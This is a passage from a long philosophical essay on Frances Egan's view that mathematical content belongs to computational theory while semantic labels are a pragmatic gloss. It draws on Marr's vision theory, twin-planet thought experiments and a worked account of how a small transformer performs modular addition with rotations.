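# Frances Egan on mathematical content, and whether semantic labels explain what neural networks do

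## What is at issue when a part of a network is said to represent something?

Frances Egan is a philosopher who studies what scientists mean, and what they achieve, when they say that a state of a brain or a computer represents something. Neuroscientists usually say that certain cells in the hippocampus represent places, and researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks now talk in the same way. A neural network is a long numerical calculation, and a unit is one of the many numbers that the calculation produces between input and output. One researcher might report that a unit "computes the cosine of this angle", and another that a unit in a different network "represents Tuesday". Both reports describe a number that changes with the input. The first describes it mathematically, and anyone with a copy of the network can check the description to several decimal places.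 The second connects the number to a day of the week, and it is much less obvious what would make that true, or what it would teach someone who already had the whole calculation.

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan summarizes the position of her 2025 book. She holds that the mathematical description is part of the scientific explanation, while talk of what a state is about is an informal gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. Many philosophers disagree with her.

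### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing neurons or a number in a computer's memory. The content is what the vehicle is about. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, describes vehicles as potential carriers of content, so a scientist can discuss a vehicle without deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Scientists usually identify vehicles by their effects on later processing.

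Anything with content can be accurate or inaccurate. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, describes this using a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the vehicle represents things correctly. The written sentence "It is Tuesday" is accurate on Tuesdays and inaccurate on Wednesdays, though the ink is the same. So a unit represents Tuesday in this sense only if a rise in its activation can be incorrect, and rising on Tuesdays is not enough.

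A much thinner notion of content is also in circulation, and it comes from the theory of computation. What makes a lump of matter an adding machine? The answer in Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, is that some mapping $I$ takes its physical states to numbers, and that the machine's causal behaviour respects the mapping. If the machine goes into state $p_1$ and then state $p_2$, this causes it to go into a state $p_3$ such that

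$$I(p_3) = I(p_1) + I(p_2).$$

The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. But one set of states can usually be mapped onto many things, and most philosophers want more than a mapping before they agree that a state is really about something.

### Why philosophers disagree about what content does

Everyone in this debate accepts that vehicles cause behaviour. A number in memory is multiplied by other numbers, the products are added up, and eventually a word appears on a screen. The day of the week doesn't affect any step in that chain. The question is whether the content explains the behaviour or only describes, in convenient words, what the causes already explain.

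In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) asks what scientists would add by writing contents next to the nodes of a complete wiring diagram, one that shows how inputs change a system's internal states and how those states lead to outputs. He concedes that the causal story is complete without the labels. He is still a realist about content, meaning that he takes it to be a real property of the system, because the diagram would be true of the system in any environment and so leaves out how the system deals with the one it is actually in. In a particular environment, the system's parts acquire new relational properties. They correlate with some outside things and not others, their effects reach particular objects, and they have a history of evolution or training that shaped them for a task. Shea thinks content is built out of facts like these and shows how the system's internal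 organization gets an external task done.

Egan accepts facts of this kind too. She counts correlations between internal states and the normal environment as part of the scientific theory, and takes a phrase like "represents edges" to be shorthand for them. On her account, a statement of content picks out whatever part of a long causal process matters to the person asking, "but content itself doesn't causally explain anything". The realist and the deflationist therefore differ less than those names suggest. They agree about the wiring, and they largely agree that the environment matters. They disagree about whether content is a further property, built from the environmental facts, that itself explains something, or a short way of referring to facts that do the explaining by themselves. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to reviewers of his 2018 book of that name, Shea reports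 that Egan objected to his account on this ground, saying that it makes contents explanatorily idle.

Some positions are more radical. On Egan's reading, Noam Chomsky regards "representing an edge" as loose talk, at best a convenient way to sort internal structures by their role in processing. Fictionalists treat all talk of mental representation as a useful fiction.

### Levels of description, and duplicates

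The vision scientist David Marr gave this debate much of its framework in his book *Vision* (1982), where he separated three levels of description for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute for the job. The algorithmic level covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums because a shop needs them to charge fairly. It might encode prices as decimal digits and carry from column to column, or work in binary, and it might do either with toothed wheels or with electronics. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing that a device adds doesn't determine which algorithm it uses. A semantic label doesn't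 clearly belong to any of these levels. Interpreters of Marr still disagree about how to understand his computational level and about what kind of content, if any, his theory of vision assigns.

Philosophers use thought experiments about physical duplicates to examine what happens to content when the machinery stays fixed and only the surroundings change. Egan, adapting a case from the philosopher Gabriel Segal, imagines a visual mechanism named Visua that works out depth from small differences between points in the retinal images. Its states correlate with the edges of nearby objects, and theorists describe it as representing edges. Twin Visua is a perfect physical copy on a planet where light behaves differently. There the same states correlate with shadows, and tracking them happens to help the local creatures see what is around them. Egan stipulates that the two mechanisms compute the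 same functions with the same algorithms and the same neural hardware. Yet "edge" is a poor label for the twin's states, so the machinery alone cannot be what makes the label fit Visua.

The duplicates show that content depends on surroundings, but they don't settle whether a label that depends on surroundings can explain anything. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, points out that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. On Orlandi's view, two states with the same inner workings may still be states of different kinds because they do different jobs, and Egan begs the question if she assumes otherwise.

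Neural networks can be duplicated in practice, not only in thought experiments (the comparison is not Egan's). A trained network is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file can make exact copies and run them on different inputs for different purposes.

### Hyper representationalism

Egan sets out to refute hyper representationalism, her name for what she takes to be the received view among philosophers of cognitive science. It is stronger than the claim that content is real. It holds, first, that internal states have their contents essentially, so that a state with a different content, or with none, would be a different type of state. This is a claim about how cognitive science classifies internal states. Egan's example of a philosopher who holds it is Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the representational theory of mind and wrote that cognitive science is mostly about "intentional states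 as such". Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something.

The view also requires that states can misrepresent. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke about fire, but neither can misrepresent. A frog that snaps at a BB pellet does seem to have made a mistake, but a theorist can say so only after settling what the frog's internal state is supposed to represent.

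This is where the remaining commitment comes in: some privileged natural relation, one that a scientist could specify without using words like "means" or "about", fixes what each state represents. The attraction is plain enough. If such a relation exists, a mechanical account of the mind would also explain how meaning fits into the physical world. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and all of them struggle to deliver one definite content:

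- Causal or informational relations. A state means *cat* if cats cause it, with some further conditions. But cat-like patterns on the retina cause it too, and so does every other link in the chain.
- Biological function. A state means whatever evolution selected it to indicate. For the frog that might be flies, or food, or small dark moving things, and defenders of the approach have at various times proposed each of these.
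- Structural similarity, of the kind that holds between a map and a city. Any set of internal states is likely to be similar in structure to many different things outside.

Egan denies that contents are essential and denies that a natural relation fixes them. She still allows for misrepresentation, but only relative to a task the theorist wants to explain.

A defender of semantic labels can give up hyper representationalism, or parts of it, and still hold that the labels explain something. Orlandi argues that a toad's neurons may represent something even if we cannot say exactly what, and that a state can have a genuine meaning in one animal even if it might have meant something else in another. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, by contrast grants Egan that content explains only if it is both essential and fixed by a natural relation, and argues that both conditions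 are met in Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition. But he loosens the second condition, asking only that the relation not depend on what is convenient for communication and that it be determinate enough to use in an explanation.

### Looking inside a network

Arguments about frogs and visual systems are awkward because nobody has the complete wiring diagram, whereas researchers do have one for artificial networks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that researchers can measure, copy and manipulate the inner workings of such models far more completely than those of brains. But researchers don't at first understand the diagram, because no programmer wrote the procedure. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, a little at a time until the outputs are good, and produces no explanation of what the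 weights do.

The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe it as the search for the mechanisms by which a trained model works. They mean mechanisms in the biologist's sense, which consist of parts, their activities, and an organization that produces the behaviour. Researchers often test a hypothesis about a part by changing its activity and observing the effect on the output. They may delete the activity, replace it with the activity from another run, or increase it.

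Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for an internal component, such as a unit or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that a network produces as it runs), and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first usage refers to a vehicle and the second to a content. It is clearer to reserve "feature" for the internal component and to call the words that researchers attach to it a semantic label. Otherwise "we found a Tuesday feature" looks like a single discovery, when it combines a claim about the network's internals with a claim about what they represent.

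Much of the relevant work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A small transformer has few parts, and a sum is enough to show what each part does. Suppose the input is "9 5 =" and the network has to produce an answer.

1. The network receives the input as a row of tokens, the basic units of its vocabulary. In a language model these are words or pieces of words. Here they are 9, 5 and the equals sign.
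2. The embedding is a table that supplies a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. From here on the calculation handles only vectors.
3. Attention moves information between positions. At the equals sign, the network calculates how much weight to give each token so far, takes a weighted mixture of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector already there. This is how information about the 9 and the 5 comes together in one place.
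4. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. In a common version it multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix: $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where ReLU is the step that removes the negatives. The numbers in the middle are the layer's units, or neurons.
5. The unembedding is a last matrix that turns the final vector into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. If $\ell_c$ is the logit for answer $c$, the network gives that answer the probability $e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, so the answer with the highest logit is the one it favours.

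### Arithmetic on a clock face

The correct answer to "9 5 =" depends on the kind of addition. In modular addition, one adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p = 12$. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because $9 + 5 = 14$, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as $9 + 5 \equiv 2 \pmod{12}$. The networks that researchers have studied most closely in this connection do the same kind of addition with a prime number in place of 12.

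A clock also shows how cosines relate to modular addition. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so nine o'clock lies at 270 degrees. Five more hours add 150, for a total of 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full circle, or two o'clock. Adding hours amounts to adding rotations, and a full circle returns the hand to where it started, so only the remainder affects its position. The cosine of the angle gives the height of the hand's tip above the centre of the dial, as a fraction of the hand's length, and the sine gives its distance to the right. A network that can use cosines and sines could therefore do modular addition by combining rotations, and some trained networks do something very like this.

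With $p = 7$, the numbers 0 to 6 can stand for the days of the week from Monday to Sunday. Four days after Saturday is $5 + 4 = 9$, which leaves a remainder of 2, or Wednesday. If the days are spaced evenly around a dial with Monday at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are each about 51 degrees from Monday, on opposite sides. Both have a cosine of 0.62, so a unit that computes only this cosine cannot distinguish them. A second unit that computes the sine can, because the sine is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. When the two units output 0.62 and 0.78, a researcher could label the pair "1" or "Tuesday". The choice of label changes neither these numbers nor any later step of the calculation. The issue is whether the semantic label adds anything to the explanation once researchers know the function and the algorithm.

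## What does Egan claim, and why?

### Computing a function

Egan's view of labels like "Tuesday" follows from her account of what it takes for a physical thing to compute a function. Her standard example is the adding machine, whose causal transitions correspond to sums under some mapping $I$ from its physical states to numbers. The correspondence must hold every time, so a rock that happens once to pass through three suitable states is not an adder.

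Egan explains in her 2020 chapter *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that the mapping has two parts. A realization function $f_R$ groups physical states into vehicles, and an interpretation function $f_I$ assigns numbers to the vehicles. In a circuit, for example, any voltage close to 2 volts might serve as the numeral "2" and any voltage close to 3 volts as the numeral "3". $f_R$ groups 1.98 and 2.03 volts together because nothing later in the circuit responds to the difference, and $f_I$ assigns the number 2 to the numeral "2". The mapping $I$ applies the two functions in succession, so $I(p) = f_I(f_R(p))$. Only the voltages, not the numbers, have causal effects in the circuit.

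To say that a device computes a function is already to give its states mathematical content. Saying that a circuit adds, for example, means treating its inputs as standing for addends and its outputs as standing for sums. The claim can still be false. If the states for 2 and 3 lead to the state for 6, the circuit isn't an adder under this mapping, though it might be a multiplier.

A description of this kind is what Egan calls function-theoretic. It explains, according to Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, partly because mathematicians already understood the function before anyone applied it to the device. A jumble of inputs and outputs turns out to be addition, and an investigator can then predict what the device will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The same description covers a pocket calculator and a human brain, which almost certainly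 add by different procedures. It idealizes a little, since there is no largest number and a calculator's display runs out of digits, but she takes it to be literally true of the calculator all the same. (The "new mechanists" in the philosophy of science reply that a model explains only so far as it reveals a mechanism's causal structure.)

### Finding edges and reaching for a cup

Nobody needs a philosopher to understand an adding machine, and Egan's main cases come from the science of vision and of movement. Marr's theory of early vision includes a filter that works on the raw retinal image, an array of light intensities. The filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. If $L(x,y)$ is the intensity at each point and $G$ is a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the output is

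$$\nabla^2 (G * L).$$

The operation $G * L$ blurs the image by replacing each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it, which removes noise. The Laplacian $\nabla^2$ then adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. A second derivative measures how fast a rate of change is itself changing, so it switches sign where the brightness is changing most steeply.

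A single row of points can show this. Suppose the intensities, already blurred, are 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10. The simplest version of a second derivative adds each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. For the six points that have two neighbours, this gives 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0. The sign changes between the 4 and the 8, where the row has its largest jump. Marr and Ellen Hildreth called such a change a zero-crossing, and their model detects edges by finding zero-crossings. None of the arithmetic involves objects or their boundaries, and Egan stresses that Marr himself treated the mathematical description as the theoretically important one.

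The other case is the model of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. A person sits at a table, looks straight ahead, and reaches for an object. The model divides the task into three computations:

1. Forward kinematics, $f(\theta) = X_{ee}$. From the joint angles $\theta$ and signals from the muscles, the mechanism computes where the hand (the "end effector") is, in coordinates centred on the eyes.
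2. The difference vector, $X_t - X_{ee} = X_{dv}$. The mechanism subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target.
3. Inverse kinematics, $g(X_{dv}) = \Delta\theta$. The mechanism converts the planned displacement into the changes of joint angle that will produce it.

If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup at (25, 30), in centimetres, the difference vector is (15, 10), so the hand has to travel 15 centimetres along one axis and 10 along the other. Egan compares this with a mariner who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to his ship, and from the port to buried treasure. He can subtract the first vector from the second to find his course to the treasure. The computation is the same, although the mariner's vectors represent the positions of a ship and treasure rather than a hand and a cup.

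### The theory proper and the gloss

The comparison with the mariner also shows what the mathematics leaves out. Vector subtraction belongs equally to navigation and to reaching, so a theory of reaching has to say more than that something subtracts vectors. Likewise, computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian would help an animal to see only in some environments, and a theory of vision has to say why it helps in this one. Egan therefore puts facts about the environment into the theory proper. For Marr's filter, the theory proper contains:

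- the function computed, the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
- the algorithm that computes it;
- the structures that the algorithm builds and maintains, which the theory sorts by their role in processing;
- the processes that operate on those structures;
- in a complete account, the way in which neural tissue realizes the structures and processes;
- the ecological component, which for the filter includes the fact that when sharp changes of intensity coincide at several scales, there is usually a physical boundary in the scene.

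In some cases the ecological component provides much of the explanation. One case Egan cites is Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of moving objects. The mechanism takes three views of four points that don't lie in one plane and computes the only rigid arrangement that fits all three. It gets the shape right because most objects in our world keep their shape as they move. Very little is known about the neurons involved, yet the theory accounts for a pattern of success and failure.

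Phrases such as "this structure represents an edge" and "the hand's position is represented here" belong to the gloss. Egan holds that the theory proper is, strictly speaking, enough to explain why the organism succeeds and occasionally fails.

She also offers a schema for the whole explanation, in which a system $S$ computes $x$ by computing $y$ in context $z$, where $x$ is the cognitive capacity, $y$ the mathematical function and $z$ the normal environment. For example, the visual system locates things by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian (among other functions) in a world where sharp changes of brightness tend to mark boundaries. The capacity belongs to the whole organism. People see things and pick up cups, while mechanisms in their brains subtract vectors. Egan thinks it is something of a category mistake to say that the person computes the Laplacian.

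Because $x$ comes from everyday ways of describing people, ordinary talk of seeing and knowing is present from the start. A reader of her précis, commenting under the name Wolfgang, objected that this makes it impossible to separate the theory proper from the gloss. He argued that an internal state correlates with many outside things, and the theorist selects the correlations that bear on the capacity she has in mind, so her interests affect the whole theory. Egan answered that an explanation need not be intentional just because its target is described in intentional terms. That is correct, since the wording of a question doesn't fix the vocabulary of its answer. But she also told him that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic notion, which concedes part of his objection. The theorist's interests do influence which correlations enter the ecological component, even though each selected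 correlation is a plain fact about the world.

### Why keep cognitive content out of the theory?

One of Egan's reasons is that the mathematical function a mechanism computes stays the same when its task or environment changes. Marr's filter would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian in a world where light behaved differently, or in a brain in a vat. It would also do so in an auditory system, and Egan finds it quite plausible that every sense has a filter of this kind. In the auditory system, nobody would say that the filter's output represents the edges of objects. If the computation were useless in some environment, a theorist might assign its states no cognitive content. The computational theory would classify the mechanism the same way in all these cases, so the classification doesn't depend on cognitive content. Leaving the environment out of the description also helps researchers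 in practice, because they can predict what the mechanism will do in surroundings where it fails at its task.

This reasoning assumes that the sciences of the mind classify mechanisms by function alone. Orlandi used the example of a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, to challenge that assumption. Orlandi grants that hearing may use the same filter as vision, but considers it an open question whether the auditory and visual states are of the same kind. Egan supports the assumption by citing scientific practice, such as Marr's preference for the mathematical description. This practice is good evidence that scientists find it useful to classify by function, but weaker evidence that they never also classify by task.

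Her other main reason is that no natural relation singles out one content. In the stock example, the state that triggers a frog's tongue could represent flies, frog food or small dark moving things. Egan adds stranger candidates, such as a stage in the life of a fly or an undetached fly part, by applying a point about indeterminacy from the philosopher W. V. Quine. These are present whenever a fly is, and a detector for them would feed the frog just as well. Egan calls looking for the single correct answer "something of a fool's errand".

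On Egan's account, researchers choose a label according to what they want to explain. A biologist interested in the frog's place in its ecological niche will say "fly". Someone interested in how catching prey keeps the frog alive may prefer "food", and someone studying the visual mechanism may prefer "small dark moving thing". Nobody says "fly stage", because English sorts the world into flies rather than stages of flies. Egan adds that the words draw attention to different parts of one causal process, "fly" to what normally produces the state and "food" to the benefits that follow from it.

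A theorist cannot assign just any content to a system's states. To claim that the states represent the Dow Jones index, one has to show that they follow the market, which, as Egan points out, requires a causal connection, barring a miracle. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with its task. These requirements rule out some contents, and the theorist chooses among the rest on pragmatic grounds, some of which are merely matters of convenience. For example, the structure that Marr calls EDGE (the capitals mark the name of a vehicle) can result from a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. Since that list is awkward, a theorist may prefer to say that a zero-crossing represents a discontinuity in the image. Egan remarks that Marr could also have named the structure "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" without changing the theory.

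In reply to this argument, Orlandi says that a toad's neurons may represent something even if we cannot say exactly what. On Orlandi's view, some attributions of content are better than others because of how the mechanism works, in which animal and in what surroundings. Part of this reply misses Egan's point, which is that several candidate contents fit all the natural facts equally well, so more knowledge wouldn't decide between them. But Orlandi could still be right that the neurons represent something. A state might have a coarse content, one that doesn't distinguish flies from food but does rule out stock prices, and Egan's own requirements of correlation and use seem sufficient to fix a content of that sort. Egan could answer that the ecological component already includes those facts and that calling them "content" adds nothing, though a realist like Shea would disagree.

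### Visua and the edgedow textbook

Egan uses a longer story to show how convenience affects the choice of content. It involves the two duplicates, Visua on Earth, whose states correlate with edges, and Twin Visua on Twin Earth, whose states correlate with shadows. In the story, the theorist who studies Visua has written a popular textbook on edge detection, and an editor at MIT Press asks for a new edition that will sell on both planets.

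Most of the book needs no revision, since the two mechanisms are computationally identical. But the word "edge" is wrong for Twin Visua, which doesn't track edges, and "shadow" would be just as wrong for Visua. So the theorist coins "edgedow" for a more general property that covers both edges and shadows, and the new edition describes the mechanism as representing edgedows.

The content edgedow still depends on the surroundings, because the new word abstracts only from the differences between two particular planets. On some Triplet Earth, a third duplicate might track neither edges nor shadows, and then it wouldn't represent edgedows. So edgedow isn't narrow, which is what philosophers call a content that all physical duplicates must share.

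Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers there want to know how an organism locates the things around it, but they now have to learn an unfamiliar vocabulary and consult a cumbersome appendix that connects edgedows with edges. The edition needs a different appendix for Twin Earth. The editor drops her plan for an intergalactic edition, which would have specified what Visua represents in any environment. Instead she commissions a separate interpretation for each world, to accompany the one account of the mechanism that holds on both.

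Egan concludes that edgedow is no less respectable as a natural property than edge, so the reason to use "edge" in the gloss is that it suits the interests and questions of a local audience. She also concludes that a computational science written for every possible audience would probably assign nothing that resembles ordinary representational content.

A realist can accept the story and still hold that the contents are real. Visua may represent both edges and edgedows, much as a scarlet coat is also red. Picking one of two truths because it reads better doesn't make the other false, or make either depend on the readers. The story shows that convenience can govern the wording. To show that convenience also helps determine the content, Egan needs her further claim that the theory proper explains the organism's success without either word. That claim is plausible enough for Visua, since the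 theory already includes the fact that the mechanism's states vary with edges on Earth.

### What the gloss is for

Even if the theory proper is sufficient, scientists add a gloss, mainly to show how the mathematics answers their original question. That question was how people see what is where, not how a brain computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and a reader who has only the mathematics may not notice that it has been answered. Describing the filter's output as representing edges makes the connection clear. Egan calls cognitive content the "connective tissue" between the mechanism and the capacity.

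Egan describes other uses for the gloss too. It helps theorists and students keep track of what is happening at each point of a long process, and lets them sort a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. It can also stand in for a theory that doesn't exist yet. A vision scientist may speak of recovering "shape from shading", or of a structure that represents edges, before anyone knows which function is involved, and the description guides the search for the mechanism. Egan counts all of these uses as heuristic, but guiding a search is a substantial service to science, so a gloss that does this is more than a translation for outsiders.

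These uses separate Egan from Chomsky, who also distinguishes the theory from its informal presentation but thinks that content belongs only to the presentation. In terms of the adder, as she puts it, he lops off the top row, where the numbers are, and keeps the structures. She objects that if a representation needn't represent anything, too many of the states between an intelligent system's input and output will qualify. She adds that computational theories do include an interpretation of their structures, as standing for mathematical objects. Finally, Chomsky wants his theories to describe a competence, such as the ability to understand speech, which a creature can exercise well or badly, and she argues that without a gloss nothing links the mechanism to that competence.

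Chomsky dismisses talk of solving problems and making mistakes as a product of our parochial interests. Egan agrees that the interests are parochial but doesn't see that as a reason to dismiss such talk. She points out that the difference between living and non-living matter is also arbitrary from the standpoint of fundamental physics, yet there is a science of biology. In *Reply to Matthen*, Egan (2014) says the computational approach commits one to mathematical content in the theory and pragmatic content in the gloss, "no less (pace Chomsky), but also no more".

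Egan is not a fictionalist either, because the vehicles in her account have effects and fictional objects cannot. She compares the vehicles with genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore some of their other properties. The realization function does the same with neural states, and if the theory is well confirmed, the resulting structures are as real as genes. Only their contents depend on interpretation, not their causal roles. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies question whether this combination is stable, calling its two halves "uneasy bedfellows".

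One awkward consequence is that a vehicle counts as a representation only because somebody has assigned it a content. Without that assignment, it may look like a link in a causal chain, and the philosopher William Ramsey has warned that a theory that leaves only "mere causal relays" has explained representation away. Egan accepts this description but doesn't think it is an objection. Biochemistry explained life without the vital force that people once believed in, and that may also look like losing the phenomenon. Her criterion for positing representations is correspondingly liberal, and she applies it to connectionist models, an older name for neural networks. If a pattern of activity in a network's hidden units helps cause the performance, and a suitable gloss assigns it a content, the model posits a representation.

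### From the 1990s papers to the 2025 book

Egan started with a dispute about physical duplicates, which she describes in her early paper *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content*, and introduced the gloss later. Individualists held that two people who are alike molecule for molecule must be alike for the purposes of psychology. The philosopher Tyler Burge denied this, and he and others thought Marr's theory of vision supported them. Both sides assumed that psychology sorts mental states by their content, so the question for both was whether content depends on the environment.

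Egan argued in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), building on her papers from 1991, 1992 and 1995, that this assumption is false for computational theories. Such theories individuate states without regard to what they represent. Shagrir (2001), in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, calls this the majority view and lists Fodor among its supporters. Fodor thought that content individuates states in psychological theories, though not in computational ones.

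If content doesn't individuate the states, it must serve some other purpose. In *Computational Models*, Egan (2010) argues that representational content is a gloss on the computational characterization of a process. *How to think about mental content* (online 2013, print 2014) added the distinction between mathematical and cognitive content. In her 2018 chapter, she named the ecological component as a separate part of the theory and called the whole account deflationary, and in her 2020 chapter she combined it with realism about vehicles. *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the account beyond science to everyday talk of beliefs and to perceptual experience.

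The status of mathematical content is the hardest thing to follow across these texts. In 2014 Egan wrote that computational structures have their mathematical contents "essentially". In the same paper she gave pragmatic reasons for attributing even this content. Theorists want a description that applies across many domains, and they take it from a toolbox of functions they already understand. In the 2025 précis Egan says that content is not an essential property of mental states and that all attribution of content has pragmatic motives. She sees "little point in asking" whether the structures in the reaching model really represent particular vectors.

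The two statements are compatible, even if the change sounds like a retreat. Orlandi reports that the book still treats mathematical content as essential to the computational characterization of a system. Egan had already noted in the 2014 paper that a property is essential only relative to some way of classifying things. If a theorist classifies a circuit as a computing device, the function it computes determines what kind of device it is. She doesn't have to classify it that way, but does so because it captures the circuit's causal organization compactly.

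But the change in emphasis affects Egan's argument. As long as mathematical content seemed to belong to the mechanism in a way that cognitive content did not, there was an obvious reason to put mathematical content in the theory and cognitive content in the gloss. If both are pragmatic, Egan needs another reason. She says that the mathematical mapping characterizes the causal organization responsible for the capacity, and is justified to the extent that it does so. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubts that the theory and the gloss can be separated so neatly. He holds that the specific content of a system's states helps determine which function it computes, which would make a computation itself partly a gloss.

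### Numbers, temperatures and beliefs

The book explains mathematical content by comparing it with measurement. Suppose a stone has a mass of seven grams. Masses and numbers share a structure, so the choice of seven isn't a fiction, but the stone has no interesting relation to the number seven. On this view, we likewise use numbers to specify a visual system's states, but the system doesn't literally represent those numbers.

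In the 2026 review, Orlandi asks why this should be called content at all, and observes that the mapping may capture a system's causal organization and predict its behaviour while treating the system as representing numbers has little explanatory value. Egan comes close to agreeing when she declines to ask what the structures really represent. She could probably give up the word "content" and lose little, since "this circuit adds" would still mean the same thing.

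Orlandi also asks, on the realist's behalf, why the mapping captures the causal organization. The realist answers that the system really does compute with vehicles that have content. This seems unnecessary for the mathematical case. The circuit adds because its parts combine voltages in the right way, just as numbers work for masses because putting two stones on a scale adds their masses.

The realist has a better case for beliefs. In the book, Egan treats "she believes that it is raining" like "it is 20°C". The clause picks out a causal complex in the person without implying that the complex has the properties of a sentence. Orlandi replies that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone, and that it is unclear what changing the scale would mean for beliefs. The ascription also has to pick out the complex that produces rain-related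 behaviour, rather than the one that produces uncontrollable laughter. A realist can explain this match as the result of a real relation between the believer and a representation of the fact that it is raining. Orlandi otherwise finds the book clear and compelling, but thinks Egan owes a more detailed account of why the words fit so well. Physicists can give such an account for temperature, because they can say which property of warm bodies the numbers measure.

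## How does a small network add numbers modulo a prime?

Brain scientists can seldom supply everything Egan puts in the theory proper, but for a small network that does modular addition, researchers can write down the function, the algorithm and the weights that carry it out. The best-known case is a transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained and analyzed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A later paper on modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), treats the algorithm for addition as fully reverse-engineered.

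### The task and the late success

The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and has to output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. Each number is a token that arrives as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks which number it is. Nothing in the input shows how large a number is or that 5 comes after 4, and the researchers could have given the tokens different names. The network has one attention layer with four heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel, and one MLP layer with 512 units. It represents each token with a vector of 128 entries.

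There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Training lowers the loss, which for a single example is $-\log$ of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps counteracting the shrinkage. They trained the network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

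By about epoch 1,400 the network had memorized the training pairs, but it still did badly on pairs it had not seen. There was little visible change for thousands of epochs, until its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered the effect because he forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation.

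A table of memorized answers would explain the network's early success, but not its later success on the test pairs, which were never in the training data.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by combining rotations, much as a clock's hour hand does. They call the procedure Fourier multiplication. For a modulus $p$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.

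1. The embedding replaces the number $a$ with $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. The frequency determines how far apart successive numbers lie. With $p = 113$ and $k = 14$, each step of one turns the point through 14/113 of a circle, or about 45 degrees. The network does this for a handful of key frequencies at once.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into a third, whose angle is the sum of theirs. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the two angles, the layers do so by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

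$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

3. The output matrices compare this third point with the position of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given $c$, the values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, so the matrices can store them as weights. This step needs only multiplication by constants and addition.

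4. The network adds up the results for all its key frequencies, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each, and the total is the logit for $c$:

$$\ell_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The correct answer has the largest sum of cosines because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If $c$ is the correct remainder, $a+b-c$ is 0 or $p$, and every cosine in the sum equals 1. For any other $c$, every cosine is smaller because $p$ is prime. On a twelve-hour clock, by contrast, a hand with frequency 2 would go round twice, so it would point the same way at one o'clock and at seven, and those two answers would tie.

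No step of this procedure divides by 113 or checks whether the sum has gone past it, because a full turn leads back to the same position, as on a clock face. In Egan's terms (the application is not hers), modular addition is the function, the combination of rotations is the algorithm, and the activation patterns that carry the cosines and sines are the structures.

### Three plus five, modulo seven

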